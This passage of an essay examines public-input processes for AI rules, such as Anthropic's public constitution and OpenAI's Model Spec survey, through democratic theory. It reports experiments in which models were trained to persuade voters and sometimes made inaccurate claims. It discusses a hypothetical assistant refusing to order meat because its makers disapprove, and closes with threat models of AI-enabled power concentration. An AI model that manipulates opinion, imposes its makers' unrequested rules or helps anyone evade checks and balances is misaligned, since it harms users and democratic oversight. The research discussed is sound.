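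The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. Its answers to opinion-poll questions were slightly less like those of Americans, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants apparently wanted an impartial assistant more than one that shared their views, so a model can follow the public's rules and still answer poll questions differently from the public.

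Anthropic kept the final decision about which principles Claude would use. It tested the public constitution on small research models, while Claude continued to use the constitution its staff had written. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Its August 2025 post *Collective alignment* reports on a study of around 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where the best behaviour may be a matter of opinion, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, but did not review the Model Spec itself.

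OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. If it measures agreement on pairs of responses, guessing would produce 50 percent. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the rules.

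Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of a model. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, existing plans and risks the participants had not been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

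OpenAI's more general post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says that such work should "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That is a large claim for a process in which the company chose the questions, selected the participants and decided what to do with the answers.

### Leaders and struggles for power

Few writers have applied Schumpeter to AI. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) do so briefly in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*. They object to describing research as democratic on the grounds that it finds out what a majority likes. Their main example is "Democratic AI", which Raphael Koster and colleagues trained to share out money in an investment game in a way most players would vote for. Following Schumpeter, Sætra and colleagues reply that democracy needs political leaders who can make strategic decisions, and that an algorithm for finding popular policies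 leaves such leaders out. They also draw on Dahl's account of organised groups and on deliberative theory.

Their point about leadership applies well to the game but less well to AI companies, which already have leaders who make strategic decisions. Those leaders don't compete for the people's vote, as Schumpeter's definition of democracy requires. Sætra and colleagues come closer to this problem when they warn that corporations with the data, computing power and expertise could run a system better described as oligarchic.

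The political scientist Henry Farrell comes close to Przeworski's view without naming him. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources that can, in the right circumstances, produce civil peace instead of chaos. He complains that AI companies prefer a version without the politics. They like to consult small representative groups about awkward questions that earn them no money, but they don't ask who should decide on new releases or who should get the profits. Farrell attributes this partly to engineers' habit of building simplified copies of complicated things, which makes them like the idea of a small group that stands for the whole public.

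Schumpeter and Przeworski did not develop their theories with AI in mind, so applying the rest of their arguments to these projects requires inference.

### Whether participants had opinions to report

Schumpeter thought people have definite wants about shoes and only vague ones about most national questions. Opinions about an AI's rules probably fall between the two. In Anthropic's pilots, many people were confused and submitted statements unrelated to AI. The organisers therefore admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it. This probably made the answers more meaningful, but it did so by leaving out people less likely to have an opinion.

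OpenAI had participants compare actual responses, much as shoppers compare shoes. A woman who reads four replies to a question about a miracle cure can probably tell which she likes best, but her choice can support several rules. If she prefers the reply that gently questions the cure to the one that calls it a fraud, she may want models to be polite, or to be cautious about medicine, or she may believe in the cure. OpenAI could use participants' written explanations to help choose between these readings, but it admits that getting from particular conversations to a general rule is "not an exact science".

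Both methods also make it easy for people to agree. Someone can agree that an AI should be both honest and kind without deciding what it should tell a user who has written a bad poem. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, since participants judged each behaviour in isolation and did not weigh principles against each other.

Researchers put the same questions to the same people roughly every two years, and Converse concluded from the results that many survey answers were close to random. Neither company reported a similar check, so it is hard to say how many of the 38,252 votes on Polis would be the same if people voted again.

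### Models that shape the opinions they follow

If a government obeyed opinions that its own broadcasters had created, Schumpeter would call those opinions a manufactured will. AI companies could be in a similar position if they take instructions from people who get much of their information from AI models.

AI models can change political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions did so by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate.

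In the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on conversations people had with AI models about the candidates before the 2024 American election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects look large beside Kalla and Broockman's estimate that ordinary campaign contact has no average effect in American general elections. But the participants had agreed to talk to a model, whereas a campaign first has to get people to listen. In Hackenburg's experiments, well over half of the effect had disappeared after a month.

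In both cases the researchers told the models to persuade, which the maker of an ordinary assistant usually does not do. An older experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) is closer to everyday use. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. The researchers chose the slant deliberately here too, but the writers' opinions shifted without anyone arguing with them.

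None of these experiments tested opinions about the rules for AI, so they show that a feedback loop is possible but not that one has distorted the companies' surveys. Using a chatbot may also make people's opinions about chatbots more genuine by Schumpeter's standard, because they can test those opinions against experience. Users soon notice if a model refuses harmless requests, but they are much less likely to notice if it consistently describes one party's policies more favourably.

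Easier persuasion could also change which opinions leaders want people to have. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model of an elite that needs majority support but can't be sure which policies it will want later. If 90 percent of the public supports a policy that the elite later wants to reverse, the elite must change the minds of more than 40 percent of the public to win a majority for reversal. If only 52 percent support the policy, it must change the minds of just over 2 percent. An elite without rivals therefore prefers a divided public, and easier persuasion lets it create one sooner. If two elites compete, a divided public is also easier for the other side to win over, so the elite with the majority may prefer consensus.

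This is theory, with no evidence that any elite behaves this way, but it suggests a weakness in methods that keep only statements with broad support. Anyone who could divide the public over a possible rule could keep it out of the constitution without persuading a majority to oppose it.

### Divisive statements

Anthropic's public constitution left out some statements that could have come from Schumpeter's chapter on the common good. Anthropic's October 2023 post announcing the results, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives two examples. One would have told the AI to put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and the other to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The organisers dropped them because neither had enough support in both groups of participants.

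Dropping the statements did not settle the disagreement. Suppose someone who may have an infectious disease asks a model how to avoid a quarantine. The model can help, refuse or try to change his mind, and each response gives some weight to his liberty and some to other people's safety. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. In practice, the answer therefore depends on the rest of its training, which Anthropic's staff designed.

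Przeworski would put a conflict like this to a vote, and the losers would get another chance at the next election. Here the question left the agenda without such a vote, and participants who wanted liberty to come first had no second round in which to bring it back. Schumpeter noticed something similar in parties that tacitly agree to avoid an awkward issue.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe Anthropic's process as a kind of majority rule. The two groups on Polis had 708 and 386 members. If 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one support a statement, about 83 percent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. Each group can therefore block a large majority. But if the only opponents are 55 people in the smaller group, about 5 percent of all participants, the statement scores about 0.86 and passes easily. The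 method protects a minority only if it is large or distinctive enough for the software to treat it as a group.

Disagreement can also disappear earlier, when developers select training data. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers often discard examples on which human raters disagree, which teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. They gave four recent models 91 test requests involving conflicting goals, disagreement between the people affected or missing information. By their standard, 13.7 percent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2 percent counting partial successes. Bao and colleagues invented the requests to expose the problem, so the figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

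Leaving out a divisive principle can still be better than imposing it. If 55 percent of people want a chatbot to be chatty and 45 percent want it to be brief, each user can choose a setting. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and suggests that a model could have several defaults. Individual settings work for tone, but not for the quarantine example, because that choice affects people other than the user.

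### A sample and a people

A random sample of 1,000 people can usually estimate the share of a country that holds an opinion to within about three percentage points, so the size of the samples is not the main difficulty. Individual statements on Polis received fewer votes, however, with an average of about 139 each (38,252 votes across 275 statements).

A more serious difficulty is deciding which people the sample should represent. Anthropic chose American adults, partly because that was manageable, but people in other countries use its models too. OpenAI recruited in 19 countries but required participants to read English. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population but supplied about a third of the participants. If 30 percent of Americans and 60 percent of everyone else wanted a rule, such a sample would show 50 percent in favour, while one that matched the world's population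 would show about 59 percent. Statistics can correct the imbalance, but only after someone has decided who belongs to the public. Here a company made that decision, which Schumpeter left to each society.

Even a perfectly representative sample of the public would not have authority to act for everyone else. Farrell takes this point from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who distinguished giving information about people from acting on their behalf. A small group that resembles the public can tell a company roughly what the public thinks. But the public did not appoint the group's members and cannot hold them to account, and the group has usually disbanded by the time other people hear its recommendations.

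Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han make a related criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*. They cite President Emmanuel Macron's experiments with citizens' assemblies in France as evidence that the approach often doesn't achieve what it promises. In the best-known case, Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly selected citizens "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later gave its treatment of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. French voters who were angry about this could vote against Macron in 2022, but people who dislike what OpenAI does with its participants' views have no comparable vote.

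### What public input can still do

Defenders of these projects can reply that someone has to write the rules. Anthropic's employees had already written a constitution, and asking 1,002 other people produced a principle about disability that the company later thought worth adding. A minimalist has no reason to object, because the survey gives better information to the people in charge, who still make the decisions. In Schumpeter's account, leaders look for grievances that others have missed, and a company may learn about such grievances from a survey.

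Modest agreement may also be enough for many rules. On a typical Polis statement, the larger side led by about 75 percentage points, which is the gap if, for example, 85 percent agree, 10 percent disagree and 5 percent pass. That is far more agreement than Schumpeter's account of modern politics would suggest. Some of it is agreement about words, though. Nearly everyone can support a rule that answers should be as objective as possible and still disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is objective. As in Schumpeter's example of health, people may share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. But participants also agreed on some fairly definite points, such as that responses should be easy to understand.

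A stronger defence draws on Ingham's argument that popular control does not require a prior popular will. The public could control the rules of AI without having a will about most of them, as long as the rules would change if people came to want something else. The objections that public opinion is vague would then be much weaker.

This standard judges OpenAI's process by what happens when the public and the company disagree. If participants want a change, reviewers inside the company consider it and may turn it down. A company might still give way because it fears losing customers or facing new laws. That would be popular control of a kind, but it would come from the threat and would exist without the survey. The survey would make it easier for the company to see what it had to do.

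### When a model's rules amount to coercion

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether the public should have any say in an AI's values. They compare democratic approaches, in which the people affected choose those values, with "epistocratic" ones, which rely on moral philosophy or experts instead. They start from reasonable disagreement about morality. Since nobody can prove which moral view is right, nobody can justify a rule to everyone just by showing that it is correct. A democratic process is supposed to provide the missing justification.

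One possible argument is that democratic approaches give better results, because people know what is good for them or because large groups of voters tend to be right. Steingrüber and Baum find both claims unproven. The second also requires voting questions to have correct answers, which is awkward for people who support democracy because they doubt that we can know the answers. They think it more promising to argue that AI rules may coerce people. For example, an assistant might refuse to order meat because its makers disapprove of eating it. To show that this calls for a democratic approach, someone would have to establish four claims:

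1. The makers of an AI can coerce its users through its rules.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified unless something justifies it.
3. A democratic process can provide that justification.
4. Experts cannot prevent or justify the coercion in some other way.

The first claim depends on what alternatives the shopper has. If she can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher, nobody has coerced her, any more than a vegan shop coerces its customers. But if one assistant becomes the only practical way to buy food, its rules begin to resemble laws.

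The third claim faces what Steingrüber and Baum call a bootstrapping problem. Any democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as that all votes should count equally, and some of the people affected may reject them. A vote can't justify the rules of voting to someone who doesn't already accept them. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". That may be too little to guide a model, and whoever fills in the rest will again impose their own values.

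Przeworski avoids the bootstrapping problem because his parties need not believe that elections are fair, only that they will do better by taking part than by fighting. But this answer does not help someone who wants to show that AI rules are *justified*. Chatbot users also cannot threaten the chatbot's maker with anything like a civil war, so the answer does not obviously apply to them.

On the fourth claim, experts might use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose we give a 20 percent chance to the view that buying meat is seriously wrong, with a value of −10, and an 80 percent chance to the view that it is mildly good, with a value of 1. The expected value is −1.2, so under this rule the assistant should refuse, even though we think the purchase is four times as likely to be fine as wrong. Somebody has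 to choose those numbers, and people who disagree about meat will probably disagree about the numbers too, so the rule doesn't end the dispute.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough by itself. They favour combining expert judgment with public participation, and adding safeguards against monopoly and against AI systems that all follow the same values. The safeguards seem the most useful part, because they would reduce coercion whichever approach the makers used.

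### Removing the people who write the rules

A minimalist would care more about who can choose and remove the people who set an AI's rules than about how closely those rules match public opinion. Przeworski told Gultasli that some authoritarian governments have genuine support because they repair streets and collect rubbish, and because people see no real alternative. By the same reasoning, 80 percent agreement with the Model Spec could be evidence that OpenAI is good at pleasing the public, but not that the public has any power over the company.

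Elected politicians can set rules for AI companies by law or appoint regulators to do it, and voters can then remove the politicians. But an election decides many issues at once, so a voter who dislikes the rules for AI may care more about taxes. American states offer some evidence, because some elect the officials who regulate electricity prices and others let politicians appoint experts, as Schumpeter would probably have preferred. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in 2003 that household electricity was cheaper where voters elected the regulators. They argue that when voters choose only a governor, other issues matter more to them than regulation, while the power companies always care about it. Cheaper electricity isn't always better, since it may leave too little money for maintenance, and other differences between the states may explain the prices.

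National elections also leave out foreigners. Kenyans took part in OpenAI's survey, but they cannot vote for the American politicians with the most power over the company. Kenya's parliament can regulate how people use AI in Kenya, but OpenAI can more easily do without Kenya than without the United States.

Company boards can act faster than legislatures and know more about the business, but the public doesn't choose them. Shareholders usually vote by the number of shares they own, and special arrangements don't necessarily give the public a say. Anthropic, for example, has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its board, but the trustees choose their own successors. Dahl's example of a hundred generals who hold elections among themselves fits this kind of accountability fairly well. Directors may check each other and behave responsibly,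 but the people affected by their decisions have no vote.

A board can also have less power in practice than on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The directors had followed the rules but could not enforce their decision, so Przeworski's question about why losers accept election results also applies to boards.

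*Democracy as a competitive discovery process* argues that political and market competition limit the damage from ignorance and opportunism in comparable ways. But customers can leave a company without waiting for an election, and a user who switches to another chatbot gets the one she chose, whereas a voter's government depends on how other people vote. The user can also try both chatbots for a week, while voters cannot try two foreign policies at once.

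But customers do not have equal votes. A bank that buys 10,000 subscriptions matters more to a company than a student who uses the free version. Many people affected by a model, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software, are not its customers. If a few large companies dominate the market, they may also have similar rules. Customers would then be in much the same position as voters in Ingham's imaginary country, where all the candidates come from one class.

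Being able to switch models protects customers from coercion, but it also defeats the purpose of some rules. If one model refuses to help a man stalk his former wife and he can easily find another that will, the first model's rule gives her little protection. It makes sense to leave tone and taste to customers, but a rule that protects other people has to bind every company, so voters should be able to remove the people who make it.

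### If force no longer depends on numbers

An election removes a government only if the government then leaves. Przeworski thought that governments leave partly because the vote reveals how strong each side would be in a fight. But he already doubted that the number of people on each side still decides wars, and AI could make that number matter even less.

*Extreme power concentration* points out that holding power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders. If machines can do their work, these people lose their leverage and rulers no longer have to listen to them. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* raises the same concern about the economy, asking what happens to democracy if capital and computation increasingly do the valuable work. Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks none of this requires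 a coup. Elections might continue but stop mattering, because a small group with much better AI could get round checks and balances that developed at human speed.

None of these writers applies Przeworski's model, but it shows what is at stake. Suppose again that the winner of each election takes 70 percent of the spoils, that all the spoils from now on are worth 10, and that fighting costs each side 0.5. A government with an even chance of re-election values its prospects under elections at 5.2. Even certain victory in every future election would be worth only 7. If automated forces give the government a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, fighting is worth 8.5, so it has no reason to hold another election. In this example, once its chance of winning a fight rises above 75 percent, no chance of re-election is high enough to make it prefer elections.

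The country might still avoid bloodshed. The opposition has a 10 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth only 0.5 to it, and it would accept 5 percent of the spoils not to fight. The country would be at peace, but its people could not remove their rulers, so it would fail Popper's test. Przeworski's case for elections depends on peace and removability going together, which they would not do here.

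This outcome is far from certain. Rulers with oil money have long been able to pay soldiers without asking voters for much, yet some oil-rich countries are still democracies. Several rival groups may also end up controlling AI. They could have good reasons to take turns in power, as the elites do in Bidner and colleagues' model, although their elections might give ordinary people little influence. Governments could require machines to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do, but whoever controls the machines might be able to change that rule.

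*Extreme power concentration* also assumes that AI systems will reliably do what their operators want, which it acknowledges is a big assumption. An operator who could not rely on AI would still need people. OpenAI's employees could bring back their chief executive in 2023 because the company could not run without them. They used that power to defeat the board, which was supposed to be a check on the company, so employees' power does not always favour accountability. But if AI could have done their jobs, their threat to leave would have given them very little power.
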